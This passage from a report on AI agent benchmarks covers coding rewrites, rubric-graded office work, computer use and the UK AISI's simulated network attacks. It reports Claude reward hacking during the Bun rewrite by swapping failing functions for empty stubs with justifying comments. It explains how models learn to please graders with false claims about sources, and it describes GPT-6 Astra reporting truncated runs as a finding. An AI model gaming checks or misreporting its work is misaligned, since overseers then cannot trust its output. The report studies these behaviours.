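The comparison put the agents at a disadvantage by giving them a single attempt, while a human programmer would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR also thinks that better instructions could fix many of the quality problems. But the comparison favored the agents by asking maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally insist on. The study covers only small changes, averaging about 17 lines in the human versions, and models that are now at least a year old. It shows that a test score can greatly overstate how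 much usable work an agent does. In METR's measure of task length, the estimate for Claude 4.5 Sonnet fell from about 50 minutes under the automatic tests to about 8 minutes under the maintainers' decisions.

### MirrorCode

SWE-bench tasks are also short. In *MirrorCode*, which Epoch AI developed with METR, an agent must rebuild a whole program without seeing its source code. The 25 target programs listed on Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* page include Unix utilities, biology tools and interpreters for programming languages. The agent gets the documentation, some example tests and a working copy of the original, which it can run to see how the program handles unusual inputs. It has no internet access.

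To solve a task, an agent must write a program that produces exactly the same output as the original on all of the hundreds or thousands of tests. Epoch AI hides about a third of the tests from the agent so that it can't just store a table of the expected answers. Scoring takes place in a separate sandbox without the original, so the agent can't pass off the original as its own program. Epoch also told an agent to cheat and found that it couldn't.

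The budgets are much larger than the $1 to $10 per task that many coding tests allow. One attempt at a large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600.

The best-known result is for gotree, a toolkit of about 16,000 lines of code for working with evolutionary trees. Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt it in 14 hours for $251. Epoch estimates, without a timed trial, that an engineer without AI would need 2 to 17 weeks. The best versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests and failed one on a rarely used command, so they don't count as solutions under the benchmark's rule.

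Rein's *MirrorCode* (2026), a notice from METR, presented the first results in April 2026 as evidence that AI can already do some coding tasks that take people weeks. The full release in mid-2026 supports this for some programs. Clark reported in *Import AI 466* that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run, and another four had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple with 61,000 lines of code. The agents struggled most with ruff (which checks and formats Python code), a mathematics package and a library for authenticating email.

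According to The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days*, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of the tasks, GPT-5.5 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 32%. Epoch thought the leading models of a year earlier would have scored about 30%. Stronger models have appeared since. Epoch's current leaderboard leaves out the small programs and allows each attempt up to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so its scores can't be compared with those in the original paper.

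The target programs are open source, so the models had probably seen the originals during pre-training. Epoch checked how much of each program the models had memorized. The models rebuilt some programs that they showed no sign of having memorized and failed on others despite showing such signs, so memorization probably doesn't explain most of the results, though it may have helped.

MirrorCode leaves out much of what makes large software projects hard. The original program fully specifies what the new one should do, whereas customers change their minds, leave things out and disagree. The agent also never has to decide what is worth building. MirrorCode scores only the program's output, so unmaintainable code scores as well as maintainable code, and METR's maintainers rejected many patches for problems of that kind. The results are good evidence that agents can work for a long time towards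 an exactly specified goal, but weak evidence about projects where people work out the goal as they go.

### Rewriting Bun

Bun, a program for running JavaScript outside a web browser, is a real project that came close to these conditions. It has more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version in Zig, a language in which programmers must release memory by hand. This led to many crashes and memory leaks, so Sumner wanted to move Bun to Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes.

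*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude did the rewrite in 11 days in May 2026. The old code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once. The work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, and Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. Sumner has an interest in the result, since he has worked at Anthropic since it bought Bun in December 2025 and used an early version of its Claude Fable 5 model.

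He supervised the work closely. Before any translation, he spent about three hours with Claude working out how to write each Zig pattern in Rust. He then tried the process on three of the 1,448 files. For each file, one copy of Claude wrote the Rust version, two others looked for mistakes, and a fourth corrected them. The reviewers worked in separate contexts, without the writer's reasoning, because Sumner found that a copy tended to be biased toward accepting code it had written.

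The first full run went wrong within two minutes, when the copies began running commands on the shared files that undid each other's work. Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he told Claude to get the code to compile, it replaced some functions that caused errors with empty ones and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. This is a form of reward hacking, since the empty functions met the goal as he had stated it. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within hours. In general, he changed the instructions instead of repairing the code himself.

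The result was unusually easy to check for three reasons. Bun's test suite, which contains over a million individual checks, is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. The Rust compiler produced a list of about 16,000 errors, which the agents could divide up and work through. The new code followed the old code almost line by line, so a reviewer could compare them side by side. Sumner merged the new version only after it had passed every test on all six platforms that Bun supports, with no tests skipped or deleted.

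Even so, the rewrite introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Zig's `assert` always runs the code inside it, while Rust drops everything inside `debug_assert!` from the version that users receive. One `debug_assert!` contained code that added a file to a list Bun needed for reloading web pages during development, so reloading worked in the developers' test version but broke for some users. The team also carried out 11 rounds of security review after the merge and set up continuous testing with random inputs.

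However, Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version fixes. He reports that Claude Code has run on the Rust version since 17 June and that barely any users noticed. Willison found evidence of the switch in his own copy of Claude Code, which contained a Bun version number that the project had not yet officially released.

In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, published in his newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, Gergely thinks that other teams could repeat the process if they have a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely thorough test suite, and money to spend on tokens without knowing how well it will work. He considers money the smallest of the three obstacles. He also quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto, who called the price an "incredible deal" but said the project confirmed his view that Fable is best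 at hard, focused tasks with clear reward functions. Most software projects have far weaker tests than Bun, and a team building a new product has no old version to compare it with.

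## Agents at office work and computer use

Most office work has no automatic checks, unlike the Bun rewrite, which came with more than a million. A manager who asks for a memo wants the right figures, a clear recommendation and no padding, and a program can check very little of that. To train agents on such work, developers use rubric rewards, where a language model grades the work against a rubric.

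### A rubric for a memo

Suppose a manager wants a one-page memo on whether to renew a warehouse lease. The agent gets a folder with the original lease, an amendment that raised the rent, a spreadsheet of costs and some emails from the landlord. Before training, an expert or a language model writes criteria for this one task and gives each a weight.

| No. | Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recommends renewing or leaving in the first paragraph | 3 |
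| 2 | Uses the rent from the amendment | 5 |
| 3 | Gives the correct five-year cost of each option | 5 |
| 4 | Warns that the company must give notice by 31 March | 4 |
| 5 | Fits on one page | 1 |
| 6 | Contains no padding | 2 |

The model writes several memos, and the grading model decides for each one which criteria it meets. The reward is the weight of the criteria met, divided by the total weight:

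$$r(x,\hat y)=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\,c_j(x,\hat y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here *x* is the task, *ŷ* is the memo, *wⱼ* is the weight of criterion *j*, and *cⱼ* is 1 if the memo meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Four memos might come out like this, with the advantages that GRPO would give them:

| Memo | Criteria met | Score | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 4, 5, 6 | 0.50 | −1.18 |
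| B | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.75 | +0.78 |
| C | 1, 2, 3, 5, 6 | 0.80 | +1.18 |
| D | 1, 2, 5, 6 | 0.55 | −0.78 |

No memo meets every criterion. If the software gave 1 for a perfect memo and 0 for anything else, all four would get 0 and the model would learn nothing from them. With the rubric, it learns to write more like B and C.

The rest of the training is the same as for mathematics. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifiable reward is a rubric with a single criterion, such as "the answer matches". *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes a project that got better results by using checkable answers for closed problems and rubrics for open-ended questions than by using either alone. Another project used rubrics in mathematics to mark down faulty reasoning that still reached the right answer.

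The usefulness of a rubric depends heavily on who writes it. A language model can write thousands of rubrics cheaply, but it may fail to give the notice date more weight than the length of the memo. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses subject experts for this reason. "Dense" means that the model gets feedback on many aspects of its work, not just one verdict at the end.

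### Pleasing the grader

Memo A took the rent from the original lease, so its cost figures were wrong too. If it had also falsely claimed that the rent came from the amendment, a grading model that did not open the lease might have accepted criteria 2 and 3 and given memo A a perfect score. The advantages would then be +1.41 for A, −0.16 for B, +0.16 for C and −1.41 for D. Training would push the model towards memos that make false claims about their sources, and slightly away from memo B, which had the right figures.

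Giving the grader the source files would fix this case. But the model can exploit other weaknesses in the grader, for example by adding a sentence for each likely criterion or by writing in a confident style that the grader tends to score highly. Rubric training works only if marking work is easier than producing it, a difference that *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) calls the generation-verification gap. If the grader can't tell a sound memo from a plausible one, the model learns to write plausible memos whether or not they are sound.

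A weighted score also treats a serious error as a small deduction or misses it entirely. A memo that met all six criteria but quoted an email the landlord never sent would score 1.0, because no criterion covers invented emails. Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives zero on its main measure to any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation. A training rubric could use the same rule, but early in training, when most attempts contain such an error, the rule would remove the partial credit that made the rubric useful.

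This may already affect released models. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user wanted. This is his impression, and a model could learn this habit from several kinds of training.

### GDPval and Agents' Last Exam

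Tests of office work have the same problem, since a person or a program has to judge the result. GDPval, which OpenAI released in September 2025, used human judges and covered 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Experienced professionals supplied tasks from their own jobs, and other professionals compared a model's work with a human expert's without knowing which was which. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert in just under half of the comparisons.

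OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra and wrote 22% fewer tokens. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol scored 5.3 points higher than its predecessor. Outsiders can't rerun the test, so these figures are useful mainly for comparing OpenAI's models with each other.

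Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, built Agents' Last Exam, a public test, to check predictions that agents would overtake people in almost all jobs in 2026 or 2027. According to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), it has more than 1,000 tasks from experts in 55 professional fields. Agents work with real software on Windows and Linux, using the screen or typed commands. Programs and AI judges then compare the agents' files with hidden reference files. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reported in July 2026 that the leading systems could complete only about one task in four.

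In November OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher on this test than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5% of the estimated cost per task. The scores include partial credit, so they don't show how many tasks either model finished. They also cover different numbers of tasks, 122 for Astra and 113 for Fable, because the leaderboard left out nine in which Fable's run used a fallback model.

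Those nine tasks could change the size of Astra's lead. Suppose, for illustration, that Astra averaged 50% on its 122 tasks and Fable 44.5% on its 113, a lead of 5.5 points. If Astra scored 100% on all nine extra tasks, it would average 46.0% on the 113 shared ones, and its lead would shrink to 1.5 points. If it scored 0 on all nine, its lead would grow to 9.5 points. The true effect is probably smaller than in either case, but the 5.5-point lead isn't precise.

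The cost figure also depends on settings. OpenAI ran Fable at its maximum reasoning setting and Astra at one called "xhigh". Mowshowitz notes that in most of OpenAI's charts, the two companies' best scores are similar, but OpenAI's models reach any given score at a much lower cost. He also reports that Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index at its maximum setting but only ties with its rivals at xhigh. OpenAI's cost advantage therefore looks better supported than its quality advantage.

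Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, object to how both tests choose their tasks. GDPval picks fields by their share of GDP, and Agents' Last Exam follows an official American list of occupations. Kan and colleagues, who write for the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue that AI's effects are very uneven and that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2. Their own test, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, finance, law and biology, and leaves out government and real estate. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. GDPx is better for tracking what the most expensive models are worth to their buyers. The broader tests are more useful for measuring how much office work agents can do, because a lot of that work is in the fields GDPx leaves out.

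### Finished work and partial credit

The Remote Labor Index consists of 240 freelance projects that paid professionals have already completed, in areas such as architecture, video, 3D design and data analysis. Human judges compare the agent's work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which they consider the agent's work at least as good, with no partial credit for the rest.

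Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the following results:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent at the index's release | 2.5% | 6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5 had the highest rate measured up to then, but the judges still preferred the human's work on about five projects in six. Part of the increase comes from better harnesses, which the Center introduced along with the newer models. The list stops at models from mid-2026, so it doesn't include Fable 5.2 or either version of Astra.

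These rates are low partly because freelance clients need the whole job done. In tests that use rubrics, models also get good partial scores but finish few tasks. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, built AA-Briefcase from projects that would take people weeks, with thousands of emails, chat messages, meeting transcripts and data files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reported that Claude Fable 5 met more of the criteria than any other model but met all of them on only 3% of the 91 tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half of the criteria.

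An agent can meet most of a task's criteria and still rarely complete the whole task. Suppose a task has 20 criteria, and an agent has the same, independent chance of meeting each one. If that chance is 85%, the agent will meet all 20 about 4% of the time. At 95% it will do so about 36% of the time, and at 99%, about 82% of the time.

In practice, errors tend to cluster, so an agent may do better than this. Rox, which makes AI software for sales teams, tested 49 models on 36 sales tasks. EconoTimes' *Rox's Revenue Bench Finds Leading AI Models Fully Complete Only About 30%* (2026) reports that most leading models met 85% to 91% of the requirements on average and fully completed about 30% of the tasks. In revenue operations, where the work needs more judgement, the completion rate was close to zero. Rox designed the test and sells products in this market, so the exact percentages deserve less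 weight than the gap between requirements met and tasks completed.

An agent also needs to get the same task right every time. AA-AnalystAgent tests whether models can find and calculate figures from real spreadsheets and reports, such as what California's Medicaid programme spent on medical transport. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly five times out of five. If every question were equally hard, that would mean a success rate of about 91% on a single attempt. About one answer in eleven would then be wrong, and a user who couldn't tell which would have to check them all.

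### Epoch AI's trial on its own work

None of these tests shows whether an employer would hand over the work. Epoch AI tried to find out by giving models its own employees' tasks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six models tested in November met Epoch's standard for an employee. The six included Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which have the two highest scores on Epoch's general index of AI ability.

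In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, the researcher Anson Ho gave the best available agents tasks that he regularly did in his job. They failed all of them, though he expected that to change by the end of the decade. He proposed repeating the exercise to see how fast the agents improved.

In October 2026, Epoch ran a larger trial with 11 tasks from five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch gave each model its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. Each model had one attempt per task, with no human help.

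Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Epoch graded the models' work by the criteria it would apply to an employee, with 100% meaning that it could safely leave the task to the model. The two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. They also report that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those tasks if a person had submitted it.

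The models did best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. They did worse when they had to use judgement or infer from examples what was wanted. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

In one failure on a research task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the token budget, the maximum amount each model could write, too low, so 22% of the runs ended before the model had given an answer. This is an easy mistake to make with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. A careful researcher would have raised the limit and started again, but Astra reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do.

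That error would be serious in a real project, because a wrong conclusion in a tidy report may go unnoticed, unlike code that crashes. To catch it, a reader would have to know enough about the experiment to suspect the token budget. The models were also better at suggesting promising research directions than at turning them into runnable experiments. The section on research inside AI laboratories covers the laboratories' tests of their models on similar work, and the section on METR's measure of task length covers METR's own tasks for measuring judgement.

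Fable 5.1 also failed at a task that required taste. Epoch asked it for a graphic and supplied many examples of its own style, but the model crammed so much information into the chart that it was hard to read. An Epoch designer given the same task made a simple chart. The examples showed what Epoch's charts look like but not what the designers had chosen to leave out.

Hong and colleagues warn against reading the 65% as two-thirds of the way to automation. The models may have met the easier criteria first, and the remaining 35% could take much longer. A reviewer also needs time to find the mistakes before fixing them, even when most of the work is good.

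Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on its first try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. Removing such tasks makes the trial harder over time, so the average score understates how much of Epoch's work the models can do. The effect is small so far. If the chart task were still included and scored 100%, and every task counted equally, the leaders' average would be about 68%.

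The trial's eleven tasks also came from a single research organisation, so they can't represent office work in general. Each model attempted each task only once, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. The models couldn't ask for comments and revise, as a new employee would. METR's coding agents had the same limitation when maintainers reviewed their patches. Some of the failures in this trial, such as the cluttered chart, look fixable with a sentence of feedback. Feedback would be less likely to fix the misread experiment, because the reviewer would first have to notice the mistake.

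### Why the same models lead the general indices

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. In October, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 led with 169, and Fable 5.1 had 166. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models. Epoch then found that Fable 5.2 didn't meet the standard it sets for employees.

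These results are compatible because an index ranks models against each other, so the best model can rank first without being good enough to replace anyone. Hong and colleagues also note that benchmark designers favour tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train their models towards the benchmarks. Both practices make the scores a better guide to work that is easy to check than to work that needs a person's judgement. A model that improves quickly at mathematics and coding can therefore rise quickly on the index while still producing cluttered charts.

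Ethan Mollick, a professor who studies AI at work, used Fable 5.2 before its release. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, he called it "almost" artificial general intelligence, which he defined as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. He asked it to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as he could tell, there were no public instructions, so the model read the code of the apps that control the keyboard, worked out how to use the keys and wrote six working games on its first try. He also asked it to start a business. It screened 22 ideas and chose a service that tells equipment sellers which local water and park projects are coming up.

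Mollick's examples are compatible with the failures Epoch found. He gave the model a lot of freedom, and almost any good game would have satisfied him, while Epoch needed a chart in its own style and an experiment whose results it could trust. Mollick also excluded most jobs from his definition, because computer work is only one part of them, and he still found areas where the model did much worse than people.

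### Sudden or gradual improvement

If models already score 65% on an employer's criteria, it matters whether the remaining improvement comes suddenly or gradually. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) describes two possibilities. In "crashing waves", AI goes from almost never succeeding at a task to almost always succeeding within a few years, giving the workers who do it little warning. In a "rising tide", success improves more evenly across many tasks at once. The MIT researchers studied thousands of real-world tasks and found that AI was improving quickly but smoothly, with waves as the exception, although evidence from METR had suggested waves.

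The difference depends on how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* hours is

$$p=\frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the model's 50% time horizon and β sets how steep the fall is. Suppose also that *h* doubles every four months. With β = 1, a given task goes from 10% to 90% success in about 25 months, which would feel like a wave to the people who do it. With β = 0.3, the same change takes seven years. In the second case, the model succeeds sometimes at long tasks and still fails sometimes at short ones, and both improve slowly. Two studies can therefore agree that AI is improving fast and disagree about how much warning workers will get.

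Gradual improvement in a model's work could lead to sudden changes in a workplace. By the earlier calculation for a task with 20 criteria, raising the success rate on each criterion from 85% to 95% increases the share of perfect results from 4% to 36%, and raising it to 99% increases the share to 82%. An employer that hands over a task only when the result needs no checking will see little change for a long time and then a lot at once. Epoch's chart-making task may be an early example. But many employers will accept work that needs some correction, and for them the change would be more gradual.

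### Computer use and OSWorld 2.0

Much office work also happens in programs that an agent can't control with typed commands. In these programs, the harness sends the model a screenshot, the model replies with an action such as a click at certain coordinates, and the harness carries it out and sends a new screenshot. The model can interpret the task correctly and still fail because it clicked a few pixels to the side of the right button.

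The original OSWorld tested this kind of work with 369 tasks on Ubuntu, Windows and macOS. *OSWorld 2.0* (June 2026) replaced them with 108 complete workflows, each of which typically takes a person about 1.6 hours. An agent might have to read invoices in an email account, check them against earlier records, correct a spreadsheet, and ask a simulated user to approve an unusual payment. It has to carry information from one program to the next, and a mistake in one program may not cause trouble until several programs later. The test runs many separate checks on the final state of the files and programs.

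Agents' Last Exam also uses professional software, but it lets agents use typed commands as well as the screen. OSWorld 2.0 focuses on how well agents operate a computer through its screen. Its workflows are hard because they are long, run across several programs and often need specialised software.

The two scores in circulation for OSWorld 2.0, 20.6% and 72.6%, measure different things, so the gap between them does not show that agents became more than three times as good over the summer. The 20.6% is binary accuracy, the share of tasks in which the agent got everything right. The 72.6% is partial accuracy, which gives credit for each check that the agent passed. OpenAI announced that score for GPT-6 Astra in September and measured it on an offline set of tasks.

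The same agent could score 72% on partial accuracy and 20% on binary accuracy. Suppose it attempts ten tasks and passes 100%, 100%, 90%, 80%, 70%, 70%, 60%, 60%, 50% and 40% of the checks. It passes 72% of the checks on average but finishes only two of the ten tasks. Converting one measure into the other requires the results for each task. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) avoids confusion by reporting the two separately.

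Agents can also have different tools. Most of the benchmark's official baselines use only the mouse and keyboard, while the LongHorizon-Harness agent can also run commands on the same machine. An agent that edits 300 rows of a spreadsheet with a short script avoids hundreds of clicks, any of which could go wrong. This is sensible, but the resulting score is weaker evidence of how well the model can operate a screen.

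OpenAI's figures are more useful for comparing its own models, because it measured both the same way. GPT-5.6 Sol, the earlier model, scored 65.7% at about 75 minutes per task, while Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes. The times are simulated estimates, so they are less reliable than timed runs. They suggest that agents may now be faster than people at these workflows, but speed matters less if a person then has to find the quarter of the checks that the agent failed.

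Anthropic has since reported a score of 89.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 on OSWorld 2.1, a later version of the test, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Astra's 72.6% came from an earlier version, so the two scores aren't directly comparable.

The strategy game Slay the Spire, in which players build a deck of cards, allows a cleaner comparison with people. An agent has to click accurately on the screen and plan many moves ahead, for hours without help. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to finish the game to winning more than 90% of runs at the basic difficulty, with GPT-6 Astra winning 98%. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% of runs, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none. The best human players win an estimated 85%.

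The game is nearly ten years old, so the models were trained on a lot of text about it. Epoch therefore also tested them on its sequel, which came out in 2026. Astra won 35% of runs at the sequel's highest difficulty, compared with about 95% for top human players. That difficulty is easier than the original's highest.

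## Agents in the UK's simulated network attacks

Breaking into a company's network can take hours of planning. The result is much easier to check than the quality of a memo, because the attacker either gains control or doesn't. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body founded in 2023, uses simulated attacks to measure how dangerous new models could be and how long they can work towards a goal without help.

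### From puzzles to networks

AISI began by questioning models in chat, then moved on to capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must find a weakness in a small test system and retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The hardest of the four difficulty levels typically requires at least ten years of security experience. No model could complete a challenge at that level before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview, then a new Anthropic model, succeeded 73% of the time, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

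Each challenge tests one skill, while a real attack can involve dozens of steps on many machines and take experts days or weeks. AISI built its cyber ranges to be closer to real attacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range as a simulated network of machines, services and weaknesses that experts have arranged into a chain. The agent starts with access to the network and tries to reach the end of the chain. A model with every necessary skill could still fail if it lost track of something it had found many hours earlier.

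### The Last Ones

The Last Ones is a cyber range that simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, from a first look around the network to full control of it, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. AISI let each agent use up to 100 million tokens per attempt, which cost about $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

In the tests that AISI reported in April 2026, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never reached the end. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish, which it did in three of its ten attempts. Its seven unfinished attempts must have averaged about 18 steps, which is more than halfway.

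AISI then received a later version of Mythos Preview. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that this version finished the range in six of ten attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in three of ten. The improvement over the earlier version's three is weak evidence on its own, because two equally good versions would differ by at least that much about one time in four. But the later version also finished Cooling Tower, AISI's other range at the time, in three of ten attempts. Cooling Tower simulates an attack on industrial systems, and the earlier version had got stuck in its ordinary IT part.

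By the same calculation as for the office tasks with 20 criteria, an agent could go from finishing three in ten attempts to six in ten by raising its success rate on each step from 96.3% to 98.4%. In real attempts, the success rate varies between steps. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI couldn't tell from the record whether models that stall lack the security skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan. A score on The Last Ones therefore depends on both abilities and is less direct evidence of sustained work than readers might assume from the 20-hour estimate.

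### How fast cyber tasks are getting longer

For a trend over time, AISI uses its larger collection of short, self-contained security tasks. It estimates how long each task would take an expert, from timed trials for over a third of them and from expert judgement for the rest. It then runs each model with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task and calculates the 80% time horizon, the task length at which the model should succeed four times in five. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes. Finally, AISI takes the best models at each date and fits the curve

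$$h(t)=h_0\cdot 2^{t/d}$$

where *h₀* is the horizon at the start, *t* is the time since then and *d* is the doubling time.

In November 2025, AISI estimated the doubling time, *d*, at 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024. Going from one-hour to eight-hour tasks takes three doublings, which would take two years on the November estimate and about 14 months on the February one.

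Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did substantially better than either trend predicted. AISI did not replace the 4.7 months with a new figure because it couldn't tell whether the two models had started a faster trend or were a one-off jump. The test also had too few hard tasks to show how long a task must be before these models start to fail regularly. Its longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five, and on the sixth once AISI removed the token limit.

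The token limit keeps the results comparable over the years but understates what newer models can do, since they benefit most from more tokens. The February estimate doesn't depend much on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

Lyptus Research made a separate estimate with ten professional security experts. It found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks, covered in the next section. The recent estimates are fairly close, but all three use the same general method, so a flaw in how it converts human hours into difficulty could affect them all.

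### Zero Energy

AISI left its ranges out of the doubling estimate because it had only two. With its short tasks nearly exhausted, it also needed harder ranges. The range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended network with a built-in route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published on 1 December 2026, describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route.

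Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months building it with the American security company SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. To succeed, an agent had to recover a credential for an administrator account in the research part of the network. AISI gave the agents this goal and no hints.

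| Model | Attempts solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 that ran to the end | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

GPT-6.2 Astra's median attempt used 73.1 million tokens, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The times measure how long the agents ran, so they can't be compared with the 20 hours for The Last Ones, which is an estimate of human working time. The times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra.

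AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the Zero Energy range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. But AISI said the range "was solved the first time we used it", according to CNA's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test*. GPT-6 Astra came out in September, about five months after AISI announced the first complete run of The Last Ones.

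AISI also observed both Astra models forming hypotheses, designing experiments to test them, and building or repairing their own tools, behaviour it had not seen in earlier ranges. The result is more informative than another planted chain would have been, because the agents had to work out a route the builders had not prepared.

However, all twelve attempts were on the same network, so they show only how reliably the model solves this particular range. If Zero Energy happens to suit the Astra models, every attempt benefits in the same way. Twelve successes out of 12 are also compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%, at the usual 95% confidence level.

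Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, from an outside evaluator, gives a broader comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (complete attack scenarios) | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, Easy | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, Medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, Hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, Elite | 0% | 0% |

FrontierCyber uses real software and hardware. Its results confirm a large improvement between the two models, but not a jump from complete failure to complete success. On a range with a single pass-or-fail goal, a model can fail almost every time until it is just good enough, and then succeed almost every time. Irregular's figures are probably a better guide to how far GPT-6 Astra is ahead of its predecessor.

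### How the test differed from a real attack

AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results measure what the models can do rather than what a member of the public could get them to do. It also ran every attempt without an internet connection.

Zero Energy had automated protection on its machines, but no security team watched for alerts or tried to stop the intruder. In a real company, defenders might have plenty of time to notice an agent that needed 15 hours. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*.

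A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, so they effectively began inside the network, though without login details. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI's review had missed the error. GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed, so the error doesn't explain why the newer models did better. But because of it, nobody knows how they would have done from the intended starting point. AISI plans to test the next version from both outside and inside the network.

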